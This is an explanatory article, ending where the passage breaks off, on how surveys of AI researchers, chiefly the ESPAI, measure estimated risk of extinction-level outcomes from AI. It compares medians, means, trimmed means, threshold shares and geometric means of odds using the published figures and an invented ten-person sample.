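# Medians, means and the high-estimate minority in surveys of AI researchers

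## The surveys and the questions they ask

Since 2016, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have repeatedly been asked in surveys how likely their technology is to end in disaster for humanity. The main source of their estimates is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 1,321 researchers how likely they thought it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' results page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), gives a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

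Both figures are correct, and both come from the same 1,321 answers. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. The mean is the ordinary average, the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. The 90th percentile is the value that 90% of answers lie at or below, and the median is the 50th percentile. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 15.6%. If the last person's answer drops from 60% to 20%, the mean falls to 7.6% but the median stays at 5%.

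A mean at three times the median indicates that some respondents gave estimates well above the median. The ESPAI has many such respondents. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something about as bad. "High-estimate minority" is a convenient name for them, though on one question they are slightly more than half.

Few people outside the field were interested in such figures until September 2026, when a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the panic that followed as the public discovered that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. The 2023 survey is still the standard reference for what researchers as a whole believe. In November 2026, *Large language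 models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 language models from 33 developers and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 human respondents.

### Who receives the survey

AI Impacts invites researchers to take the ESPAI based on where they have published, regardless of their interest in risk. In 2016 and 2022 it invited those who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the top machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. AAAI and IJCAI cover a wider range of AI topics than the original pair, but the change doesn't seem to have spoiled comparisons between years. Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample.

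The number of respondents rose from 738 in 2022 to 2,778 in 2023, only partly because of the extra venues. In 2022 the team contacted a random half of the eligible authors, because it was sharing the collected email addresses with another survey. In 2023 it tried to contact all of them. It gathered about 21,800 names from papers published the year before and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but messages to 1,607 of those people bounced or failed. Of the remaining 18,459, 15% answered at least one question, compared with 17% in 2022.

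A response rate of 15% is ordinary for this kind of survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. A later survey of AI researchers, which was about 50% larger and used similar recruiting methods, had a response rate of 4%. Even so, 85% of the people contacted did not reply. If their opinions differ from those of the people who did, the results will be off, an error that statisticians call non-response bias.

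AI Impacts tried to limit it by paying participants and by being vague. Before the main launch in 2023, it offered 1,003 randomly chosen researchers $50 to take part and offered another 1,003 nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everybody, including the unpaid group. It also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. The questionnaire takes a median of perhaps 16 minutes.

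The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that people wouldn't opt in or out because of their views on catastrophe. But the emails also linked to earlier rounds of the survey and named some of the organisers and their affiliations. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that these affiliations connect the organisers with the AI safety community. A curious recipient could have guessed some of what the survey would ask, though most people who receive a mass email probably wouldn't look that closely.

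Grace also describes the 2024 results as "coming soon", so people still use the 2023 figures. These show what researchers thought in October 2023, before three years of very rapid progress.

### Why different people get different questions

Each respondent sees only a randomly selected part of the questionnaire, and most questions go to between 5% and 50% of participants. This lets the survey cover many topics while staying short for each person. Because the selection is random, the group that receives each question is still a fair sample of everyone who responded.

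AI Impacts reports that 97% of respondents answered a question about the long-run impact of AI, which gave human extinction as its example of the worst outcome, and 95% answered one of three questions directly about extinction. Only 655 people answered a particular one of those three, which has caused confusion because readers may conclude that most participants refused to address the subject.

Random assignment also shows how much an answer depends on the wording of the question. The best illustration comes from the survey's timing questions and involves high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, a term that also appears in one of the risk questions. AI Impacts defines HLMI as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury,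 and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI arrives when machines could do all the work, whether or not anyone uses them for it.

In 2023, the combined forecast of respondents who got this question was a 50% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2047. Other respondents got a question about the "full automation of labor", when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than humans. Their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116. The forecasts are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the two milestones should therefore fall close together. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. The two sets of questions also had different lead-ins, which may have contributed. The gap is a good reason to check the wording closely before reading much into any single number from the survey, including the 5%.

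### The four questions about the worst case

Everyone who got far enough into the 2023 survey answered the long-run impact question. Respondents were told to assume "that HLMI will at some point exist" and rate how good or bad its overall effect on humanity will be "in the long run" by dividing 100% among five outcomes. The best was "extremely good", with rapidly growing human flourishing as its example, and the worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as its example. Between them came two milder outcomes, "on balance good" and "on balance bad", and a roughly neutral one.

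Later each respondent received one of three questions that ask directly for the probability of extinction. All three cover extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and *extinction-level outcome* will mean either of these. The general question asks about "future AI advances" causing such an outcome. The loss-of-control question instead gives the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The hundred-year question adds "within the next 100 years" to the general one. About half of the respondents got the general question, and about a quarter got each of the others.

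| Question | Assumes HLMI? | Cause | Period | Form of the answer | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact | Yes | HLMI | The long run | 100% divided among five outcomes | 2,704 |
| General | No | Any future AI advances | No limit | One number on its own | 1,321 |
| Loss-of-control | No | Human inability to control advanced AI | No limit | One number on its own | 661 |
| Hundred-year | No | Any future AI advances | Next 100 years | One number on its own | 655 |

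People often quote these questions as if they were interchangeable, but a careful respondent would have reason to answer each one differently.

The long-run impact question assumes that HLMI will exist, while the general question does not. A researcher might think there is an even chance that HLMI will ever exist, a 10% chance that it would wipe humanity out if it did, and no such danger from anything less advanced. This researcher should put 10% on the worst outcome in the long-run impact question but answer 5% to the general question, which also counts the possibility that HLMI never arrives. "Extremely bad" is also a wider category than extinction or disempowerment, since extinction is only the example given. Both differences should make answers to the long-run impact question higher than answers to the general one. In 2023 the mean was instead lower for the long-run impact question, at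 9% compared with 16.2% for the general question.

The answer format may be part of the explanation. When respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, they see the other four listed alongside the worst one, and every point they give the worst outcome leaves fewer for the rest. Typing one number into an empty box involves no such trade-off. However, nobody has isolated this effect in the ESPAI, and the two questions differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to settle it.

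The group asked about losing control of AI systems gave a median probability of 10% for an extinction-level outcome, while the group asked the general question gave 5%. The general question covers loss of control as well as other causes, such as somebody deliberately using AI to build a weapon that kills everyone, so a consistent person can't give it a lower probability. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, and some of the difference may be chance. But spelling out a mechanism can make an outcome easier to imagine, and that may well have happened here.

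The answers to the hundred-year question are more consistent. A catastrophe within a century would also count under the general question, so the hundred-year figures should be no higher than the general ones. The median is the same, at 5%, and the mean is a little lower. AI Impacts therefore argues that 5% is a floor, because if the middle respondent sees a 5% chance within 100 years, the chance over all time must be at least that.

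AI Impacts included the word "disempowerment" to capture futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people stay alive. That is sensible to ask about, but when a respondent answers 10%, nobody can tell how much of it stands for everyone dying and how much for humans living on with no say in what happens. Grace suspects that the share for literal extinction may be low, since some respondents mentioned other kinds of disaster in their comments.

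The surveys have added questions over time, so they provide limited evidence about trends. Only the long-run impact question was in all three published rounds, and its median for the worst outcome was 5% each time. The earliest results for the general and loss-of-control questions are from 2022, with just 149 and 162 answers, and the hundred-year question was new in 2023.

### The comparison with people who work on risk

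People arguing about AI risk usually cite the ESPAI's figures alongside those from a risk-focused group, meaning people whom a surveyor has chosen because they work on AI safety or on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects). Such groups tend to give much higher probabilities. Outsiders want to know whether that is because the group's members have studied the problem or because worried people choose that line of work, and the views of the rest of the field seem like a way to find out. The median is the most convenient summary of those views because it is the survey's headline figure and readers easily take it for the view of the typical researcher.

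A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a 2021 survey of a risk-focused group, looked up three earlier anonymous surveys, including the first ESPAI, and observed that each had "notably lower mean/median estimates" on somewhat similar questions. The observation is reasonable, but it groups means and medians together, and the size of the gap can depend a great deal on which one is used.

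A comparison between two groups can change a lot depending on whether it uses medians or means. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides an example from the audience at an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the audience answered an adapted version of the ESPAI's general question. Their median answer fell in the band from 40% to 60%, and their mean was 50.5%. If one takes the middle of that band, the audience's median was ten times the researchers' median, while its mean was about three times theirs. The audience had chosen to attend but was not strictly a risk-focused group, and the paper includes the caveat that the populations, wording, answer format and dates all differed. Those differences affect what either ratio tells us about the two groups, but they can't explain why one ratio is about three times the other, because both ratios compare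 the same two sets of answers.

The mean reflects how high the highest estimates are, while the median mostly does not. The reported gap between the field and the AI risk community may therefore be largely a gap between the field's median and its own high-estimate minority. If so, a substantial part of the field already holds opinions fairly close to those of risk-focused groups, and the usual practice of quoting the median obscures this.

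Any survey with some spread in its answers will have a minority who gave high ones, so finding such a minority among AI researchers means little by itself. The finding has substance only if the minority is large, its members meant roughly what they typed, and they didn't end up in the sample because worried people are more likely to fill in surveys. Their answers also have to resemble those of risk-focused groups, and being above 5% is not enough for that. A researcher who says 10% belongs to the high-estimate minority but is still far from somebody who says 50%.

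## How the researchers' answers are distributed

The published survey figures show how large the high-estimate minority is and roughly how high its answers go. The earliest come from the first ESPAI, which drew 352 respondents in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that the median respondent gave a 5% probability to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome. In 2019, a separate team asked a similar question of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported their median answer as 2%. AI Impacts repeated the long-run impact question in 2022 and 2023 and added the direct questions.

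| Survey | Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | Long-run impact | 352 at most | 5% | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Long-run impact (different HLMI) | 373 | 2% | – | – |
| ESPAI 2022 | Long-run impact | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| ESPAI 2022 | General | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| ESPAI 2022 | Loss-of-control | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
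| ESPAI 2023 | Long-run impact | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| ESPAI 2023 | General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| ESPAI 2023 | Loss-of-control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| ESPAI 2023 | Hundred-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Dashes mark missing figures. With the 2024 results still to come, the 2023 figures are the latest of their kind.

The last column must include respondents who answered exactly 10%. Grace and colleagues describe these respondents as giving "at least a 10% chance" in some places and "a greater than 10% chance" in another, and the difference could be large because 10% is a natural answer to type. On the loss-of-control question, the median is exactly 10%, and 51% of respondents fall in the last column. If all of them had answered more than 10%, the median would have been above 10% too. Including answers of exactly 10% also fits the label on the team's own chart ("10% or higher").

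Sampling error is small for the larger groups. The 1,321 answers to the general question have a standard deviation of 23 points, so their mean has a margin of error of about ±1.2 points. That margin accounts for chance in who got which question and who replied, but not for non-response bias, which could be much larger.

The low median in 2019 is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues asked most of their respondents about a weaker kind of HLMI, machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them. The ESPAI's version has to do every task better and more cheaply. Respondents may have seen less danger in the weaker version. A modest difference in opinions could also produce a lower median. In 2023, 42% of respondents to the long-run impact question gave the worst outcome less than 5%, so the median would have fallen below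 5% if another 8% of respondents had done the same.

Some surveys of the field don't ask for probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, 36% of whom agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Someone who calls an outcome plausible might give it a 1% chance or a 30% chance, so this figure is not in the table. It does suggest that surveys run by other researchers also find a sizeable worried minority.

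### What changed between 2016 and 2023

The median answer to the long-run impact question did not change between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but the answers above the median moved quite a lot. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) shows every respondent's answer from both surveys in order. The share of respondents who put at least 50% on the worst outcome rose from 3% to 9%.

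Answers to this question were less pessimistic in 2023. The share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Only one in ten respondents gave it a 25% chance or more, so the share giving it 50% or more almost certainly fell too.

The 2022 and 2023 surveys both had a median answer of 5%, but the 2022 survey came much closer to a median of 10%. In 2022, 48% of the 559 respondents answered 10% or higher, and the median would have been 10% if about a dozen more had done so. In 2023, more than 300 additional respondents would have had to answer 10% or higher.

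Answers to the general question don't suggest that researchers became less worried between the two surveys. The mean was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, and the spread hardly changed. Only 149 people answered the question in 2022, so a small change could have gone unnoticed, but a fall of five points, like the one on the long-run impact question, would probably have shown up. The two questions about catastrophe are closely related, so it is hard to say why researchers answered the long-run impact question more optimistically in 2023 but not the general one.

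### Clustering on round numbers

On the direct questions, respondents could type any number, but they mostly seem to have typed round ones. The median answer to the general question is 5%, so at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less. Another 47% answered 10% or more. That leaves at most about 3% of respondents, or some 40 people out of 1,321, who gave an answer between 5% and 10%.

The quartiles also suggest that the answers are skewed upward. Grace and colleagues give the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, for each direct question. For the general question, the range is 19 points. The 25th percentile must be between 0% and the median of 5%, so the 75th must be between 19% and 24%. If both are numbers that people would naturally type, the only likely pair is 1% and 20%. The same reasoning gives 1% and 30% for the loss-of-control question,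 where the range is 29 points. For the hundred-year question, the range is 19.9 points, which suggests 0.1% and 20%.

If these inferences are right, a quarter of respondents to the general question answered 1% or less, and another quarter answered 20% or more. On the hundred-year question, about a quarter answered 0.1% or less.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) found that a quarter of respondents to the long-run impact question put the probability of the worst outcome at 0%.

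| Probability of the worst outcome, 2022 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| Above 0% but below 10% | 27% |
| 10% up to just under 50% | 39% |
| 50% or more | 9% |

The published figures for 2023 use different cut-off points. In that survey, 42% of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability below 5%, 20% gave it from 5% to just under 10%, 28% gave it from 10% to just under 25%, and 10% gave it 25% or more. At most 36% can have answered 0%, because 64% gave a nonzero probability to both the best outcome and the worst.

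Because answers cluster, with few between 5% and 10%, the median of the general question can't rise gradually as opinion shifts. It stays at 5% until about half of the respondents answer 10% or more, and then jumps to 10%.

This helps explain why the loss-of-control question has twice the median of the general question. The share answering 10% or more was 51% on the loss-of-control question and 47% on the general one, a small difference that put one just above half and the other just below. The means were 19.4% and 16.2%. That gap is a little under three times its standard error, which is probably too big to be pure chance, so the wording seems to have had some effect, but it raised the average answer by only about a fifth.

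### How high the upper half must go

The median and the mean together say something about the people above the median, even without the individual answers. Split the respondents to the general question into a lower half and an upper half. The overall mean is the average of the two halves' means:

mean = (lower-half mean + upper-half mean) ÷ 2

Nobody in the lower half answered more than 5%, so the lower half's mean is at most 5%. The overall mean is 16.2%, so the upper half must average at least 2 × 16.2% − 5% = 27.4%.

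This figure is a minimum because it assumes that everyone in the lower half answered 5%, the highest answer possible in that half. If a quarter of all respondents answered 1% or less, the lower half averages at most 3% and the upper half at least 29.4%.

On the general question, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more, and this high-estimate minority must have averaged at least 28% and at most about 35%. The lower figure assumes that the other 53% contributed as much to the mean as possible, with 50% answering exactly 5% and 3% answering just under 10%. Their answers would then contribute about 2.8 points of the 16.2% mean, leaving 13.4 points to come from the minority. The higher figure assumes that nearly everyone below 10% answered 0%, so that the minority accounts for almost the whole mean.

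| Question, 2023 | Upper half averages at least | Those giving at least 10% average |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact | 13% | 14% to 21% |
| General | 27.4% | 28% to 35% |
| Loss-of-control | 28.8% | 28% to 38% |
| Hundred-year | 23.8% | 27% to 34% |

On the direct questions, the high-estimate minority averages around 30%. The 10% threshold is low, so the finding would be much less interesting if everyone in the minority had answered exactly 10%, but the overall mean of 16.2% rules that out.

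The typical member of the minority did not necessarily answer 30%, because the highest answers pull the average up, as they do in the whole sample. Given the quartiles inferred above, the quarter of respondents with the highest answers to the general question must average between about 40% and 54%. Those between the median and the 75th percentile answered 20% at most. The minority therefore includes a large group at 10% to 20% and another large group well above 20%.

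Estimates are much lower on the long-run impact question. Respondents who gave the worst outcome at least 10% average 21% at most, and the upper half of the sample could average as little as 13%. The difference must come from the questions themselves, not from who received them, because nearly all respondents answered this question and then one of the direct questions. Anyone describing how worried the minority is therefore has to specify the question.

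### Skew and heavy tails

"Heavy-tailed" may not be the right term for a distribution like this, because in statistics it usually describes quantities with no upper limit, such as wealth or insurance claims, where extreme values are common enough that a single case can dominate the total. If a billionaire walks into a room of 1,320 ordinary people, the average wealth in the room no longer reflects what a typical person there has.

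Because probabilities stop at 100%, one person among 1,321 can move the mean by at most 0.08 percentage points, by switching from 0% to 100%. A few outliers therefore can't raise the mean from 5% to 16.2%. In the 2022 answers to the long-run impact question, the 9% of respondents who answered 50% or more contributed at least 4.5 of the 14 percentage points in the mean, and perhaps a good deal more, but that group included about 50 people.

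The answers are strongly skewed, with most bunched near the bottom of the scale and the rest stretching a long way up. On the general question, if the 25th percentile is 1% and the 75th is 20%, they lie 4 points below the median and 15 points above it. The standard deviation, at 23 points, is larger than the mean. A bell curve describes these data very poorly, because one with the same mean and standard deviation would put nearly a quarter of the answers below 0%.

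However, the skew depends on measuring the answers in percentage points. Answers can also be expressed as odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, 5% is 1 to 19, and 1% is 1 to 99. The logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is a scale on which equal steps multiply the odds by equal amounts. It has no floor or ceiling, so answers near 0% aren't squashed together as they are on the percentage scale.

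On the general question, the odds increase by a factor of about 5.2 from the 25th percentile to the median, and by about 4.8 from the median to the 75th percentile. These two steps are almost equal in log-odds, so the middle half of the answers is nearly symmetrical on that scale.

On the other direct questions, the skew reverses when measured in odds, and the long tail consists of people who think the risk is tiny. For the hundred-year question, going from 0.1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about 53, while going from 5% to 20% again multiplies them by about 4.8. For loss of control, the lower step multiplies the odds by 11 and the upper one by just under 4.

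On the log-odds scale, an answer of 0% is infinitely far from every other answer, because the logarithm of zero odds is minus infinity. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the worst outcome at 0%. Many of them presumably meant "very unlikely" and rounded down, but there is no way to tell from the survey whether they meant 0.4% or one in a billion, which are far apart on this scale.

Which scale is better depends on the purpose of the comparison. Researchers who answer 20% and 5% differ by 15 percentage points on how likely an extinction-level outcome is, while those who answer 1% and 0.1% differ by less than one point. If those points are what matters, the ordinary scale is the natural choice, and the high answers stand out. If the purpose is to compare how differently people have judged the evidence, the other scale is more suitable. On that scale, 0.1% is further from the median than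 20% is, so it is odd to treat only the 20% answer as extreme.

### One spread or two camps

A mean well above the median could come from a field divided into two camps, with most researchers unconcerned and a minority convinced that disaster is likely. It could also come from a single skewed distribution, in which answers gradually become rarer as the estimates get higher. These are quite different pictures of the field, and the mean and median aren't enough to tell which is right.

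Many respondents to the general question gave answers between 5% and 63%, so they don't divide neatly into a low camp and a high camp. If 81% had answered 5% and the other 19% had all answered about 63%, the median (5%), mean (16.2%) and standard deviation (23 points) would have been the same as in the real survey. But only 19% would have answered 10% or more, compared with 47% in the real survey, and the 75th percentile would have been 5% instead of about 20%.

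The long-run impact question gives more direct evidence. In 2022, about four times as many respondents gave the worst outcome a probability between 10% and 50% as gave it 50% or more. In 2023, 28% of respondents gave it between 10% and 25%, and only 10% gave it a higher probability. Any researchers who were sure of catastrophe would be in the highest group each year, and most of the high-estimate minority fell below that group.

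Individual respondents also tend to have both high hopes and serious fears. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, something like extinction. They made up about 33% of all respondents, and 58% of all respondents gave that outcome at least 5%, so more than half of the people who saw a real chance of it were optimists. Among pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. These figures support AI Impacts' conclusion that there are few confident optimists or pessimists about advanced AI.

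The distribution of answers to the direct questions is less certain, because those questions did not ask about good outcomes and the published shares stop at the 10% threshold. Respondents like round numbers, so many of the highest answers could be exactly 50%, and a chart might then show a second, smaller hump there. That hump would be hard to interpret, because 50% can be a considered forecast or a way of saying "I don't know". But there would still be a spread of answers below it, at 10%, 20% and 30%.

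## What each way of summarising the answers computes

The spread of answers is too wide to fit in a headline, so anyone who reports it has to choose an aggregate, one number computed from many people's answers. The usual choices are the median and the mean. Analysts of expert forecasts also use the trimmed mean, the share of answers above a threshold and the geometric mean of odds. These aggregates can differ a lot on the same data because they measure different things.

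A small invented sample makes the differences easier to follow. Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities for an extinction-level outcome:

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 80%

The numbers are made up, but the median and mean are close to those of the ESPAI's general question. In the formulas below, n is the number of answers, and x₁ to xₙ are the answers from lowest to highest.

### The median and the mean

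median = the answer in position (n + 1) ÷ 2

With ten answers in ascending order, the median is by convention the average of the fifth and sixth. Both are 5% here, so the median is 5%. At least half of the respondents gave an estimate of 5% or lower, and at least half gave 5% or higher.

mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) ÷ n

The ten answers add up to 164, so the mean is 16.4%. Seven of the ten researchers gave a lower number, so the mean describes a typical respondent poorly. It is the probability you should assign to the outcome if you are going to pick one of the ten at random and adopt that person's view. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that averaging gives exactly the right probability when one of several alternatives applies and the weights match the chance of each. For the ten researchers, this condition holds if one of them has the right probability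 and each is equally likely to be that person.

The median and the mean are also both "closest" to the ten answers, by different measures. The median minimises the total gap between itself and the answers, and the mean minimises the total of the squared gaps, as *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) notes. Squaring gives large gaps far more influence. Measured from 5%, the squared gaps in the sample add up to 7,166, and the 80% answer alone accounts for 5,625 of that, so the mean has to be well above 5% to minimise the total. With plain gaps, moving up one point from 5% would bring four answers a point closer and take six a point further away, so the median stays at 5% however far above it those four answers are.

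If the researcher who answered 80% drops out, the mean falls from 16.4% to 9.3%, but the median stays at 5%. This stability is the usual reason for preferring medians when a few answers might be careless or extreme.

The same property can hide a real change in the high-estimate minority. Suppose the four researchers who answered more than 5% become convinced that catastrophe is coming and change their answers to 90%. The mean rises to 37.4%, but the median is still 5%.

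### Trimmed means

A trimmed mean drops the same number of answers from each end and averages the rest. If k is the number dropped from each end, then:

trimmed mean = (xₖ₊₁ + … + xₙ₋ₖ) ÷ (n − 2k)

The trimmed mean is the average of the answers left after removing the most extreme ones at both ends. Removing the 0% and the 80% leaves eight answers that add up to 84, so the trimmed mean is 10.5%.

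Trimming shifts the mean of skewed data even though it removes as many low answers as high ones. In this sample, the 0% answer is 16.4 points below the mean and the 80% answer is 63.6 points above it, so removing both lowers the result a lot. Further trimming lowers it more. Dropping two answers from each end gives 7.2%, dropping three gives 5.5%, and dropping four leaves only the two middle answers and gives the median, 5%. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, a paper on forecasts of infectious disease, describes the median as the most extreme form of this kind of trimming.

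Anyone who reports a trimmed mean therefore has to choose how much to trim, from nothing, which gives the mean, to all but the middle, which gives the median. In the sample, that choice can produce anything from 16.4% to 5%, so a trimmed mean isn't much use unless the amount trimmed is reported too.

### The share above a threshold

share at or above t = (number of answers that are at least t) ÷ n

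Four of the ten researchers answered 10% or more, so the share at a threshold of 10% is 40%. This is a percentage of people, but it is easy to mistake for a probability when it appears next to a median of 5% and a mean of 16.4%.

The share depends heavily on the threshold. It is 60% at a threshold of 5%, 30% at 20% and 10% at 50%. Whether answers equal to the threshold count also matters, because only 30% of the sample answered *more* than 10%.

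Changing an answer changes the share only if the answer crosses the threshold. If the four highest answers rise to 90%, the share answering 10% or more stays at 40%, just as the median stays at 5%. But the share also shows how close the median is to moving. The median can be 5% whether 10% or 49% of people answer 10% or more.

### The geometric mean of odds

This aggregate averages the answers as log-odds instead of percentages. The calculation converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability:

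combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

combined probability = combined odds ÷ (1 + combined odds)

Taking the ordinary average of the log-odds and then undoing the logarithm gives the same result, and is easier to do by hand.

One researcher in the sample answered 0%, which gives odds of zero. Anything multiplied by zero is zero, so the aggregate is 0% whatever the other nine people answered. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024), a thesis, avoids this by defining the method only for forecasts that give every outcome a nonzero probability. People who work with real answers usually replace the zeros. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes moving answers of zero or one slightly away from the extremes before the calculation. Suppose the 0% becomes 1%.

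| Answer | Researchers | Odds | Log-odds of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (including the replaced 0%) | 3 | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 2% | 1 | 1 to 49 | −3.89 |
| 5% | 2 | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| 40% | 1 | 2 to 3 | −0.41 |
| 80% | 1 | 4 to 1 | +1.39 |

The ten log-odds add up to about −26.2, and their average is −2.62. Undoing the logarithm gives odds of about 0.073 to 1. Dividing 0.073 by 1.073 gives a probability of 6.8%.

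So the geometric mean of odds is a little above the median and far below the mean. Neyman interprets it using the fact that log-odds measure the strength of evidence. If all the researchers began with the same probability and then each saw some evidence, the geometric mean gives what a hypothetical expert would believe after seeing evidence of average strength. It summarises how the group has read the evidence and may not match any member's opinion.

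When a question has more than two possible outcomes, the summarised probabilities may not add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on combining forecasts, gives the example of three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The mean for each outcome is one third, so the means add up to 100%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 32.5% for each, which adds up to slightly less than 100%. The median is 25% for each, which adds up to only 75%. Medians can also fail to add up to 100% on the ESPAI's long-run impact question, where each respondent divides 100% among five outcomes.

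### Very small answers

The 6.8% depends on the decision to turn 0% into 1%, and other replacements give quite different results:

| The 0% answer becomes | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 16.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.0001% | 16.4% | 2.8% |
| Removed from the sample | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The choice among the three replacements hardly affects the mean. The difference between 1% and 0.0001% is less than one percentage point, so it shifts the mean of ten answers by less than a tenth of a point. On the log-odds scale, the same change covers 9.2 units, while going from 1% to 80% covers only 6.0. One researcher who moves from 1% to 0.0001% therefore lowers the log-odds aggregate by more than another could raise it by moving from 1% to 80%.

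*Average probabilities, not log odds* compares the two methods in its title using pairs of forecasts. Averaging 10% with 0.1% gives about 5%, and so does averaging 10% with 0.0000000001%. The geometric mean of odds, which is equivalent to averaging log-odds, gives about 1% for the first pair and about one in three million for the second. According to the essay, a single unreliable source can therefore have an unlimited effect on an average of log-odds but only a limited effect on an average of probabilities.

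In a large survey, one tiny answer has very little effect on the geometric mean of the odds. With 1,321 respondents, a single person would have to divide their own odds by a number about 400 digits long to halve the mean. The practical problem arises when many people answer 0%, as a quarter of respondents did on the long-run impact question in 2022. With that many zeros, replacing each one with 0.0001% instead of 1% divides the mean by ten. The analyst's choice of replacement could then matter more than any plausible change in what the worried respondents think.

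Answers of 100% cause the same problem at the other end, since their odds are infinite. If a sample contains both a 0% and a 100%, the formula gives no result. Tammet and colleagues point out that software that returns 50% in this case is applying a convention, not the formula.

### Why a median on a round number jumps

The next table shows all five aggregates for the invented sample after several changes. The trimmed mean drops one answer from each end, and the geometric mean of odds uses 1% instead of 0%.

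| Sample | Median | Mean | Trimmed mean | Share at 10% or more | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 16.4% | 10.5% | 40% | 6.8% |
| Without the 80% answer | 5% | 9.3% | 6.3% | 33% | 4.5% |
| Every answer above 5% becomes 90% | 5% | 37.4% | 35.5% | 40% | 18.6% |
| Both 5% answers become 10% | 10% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 60% | 7.8% |

In the last row, two people have become slightly more worried, which raises the mean by one point but doubles the median. In the row above, four people became nearly certain of disaster, but the median didn't change.

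Even one person can double the median. If an eleventh researcher, who answers 10%, joins the original sample, the median becomes the sixth answer, which is 5%. If one of the two researchers at 5% then switches to 10%, the median rises to 10%, while the mean rises by less than half a percentage point.

The cause is the gap between 5% and 10%. The ESPAI's answers also seem to have this gap, because respondents favour round numbers. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, studied percent-chance answers in a long-running US survey and found that about half of respondents rounded less near the ends of the scale than in the middle, while only about 5% did the opposite. If AI researchers round in a similar way, a median near 1% could move in small steps, but one at 5% or above has to move in larger ones.

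The mid-quantile, which appears in *Mid-quantile regression for discrete responses* (2019), is one way to smooth out the jumps. It counts half of the people who gave each answer as below that answer, then draws a straight line from each answer to the next. In the eleven-person sample, four people are below 5% and two are at it, which puts 5% at position 5. Six are below 10% and two are at it, which puts 10% at position 7. The halfway point of the sample is 5.5, a quarter of the way between those positions, so the smoothed median is a quarter of the way from 5% to 10%, or 6.25%. After one researcher switches from 5% to 10%, the smoothed median rises to 7.5%, while the ordinary median goes from 5% to 10%.

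### Sampling error and disagreement

Any aggregate from a survey would have come out a little differently if other people had happened to take part. That is sampling error. For the mean, the usual measure of it is the standard error:

standard error = standard deviation ÷ √n

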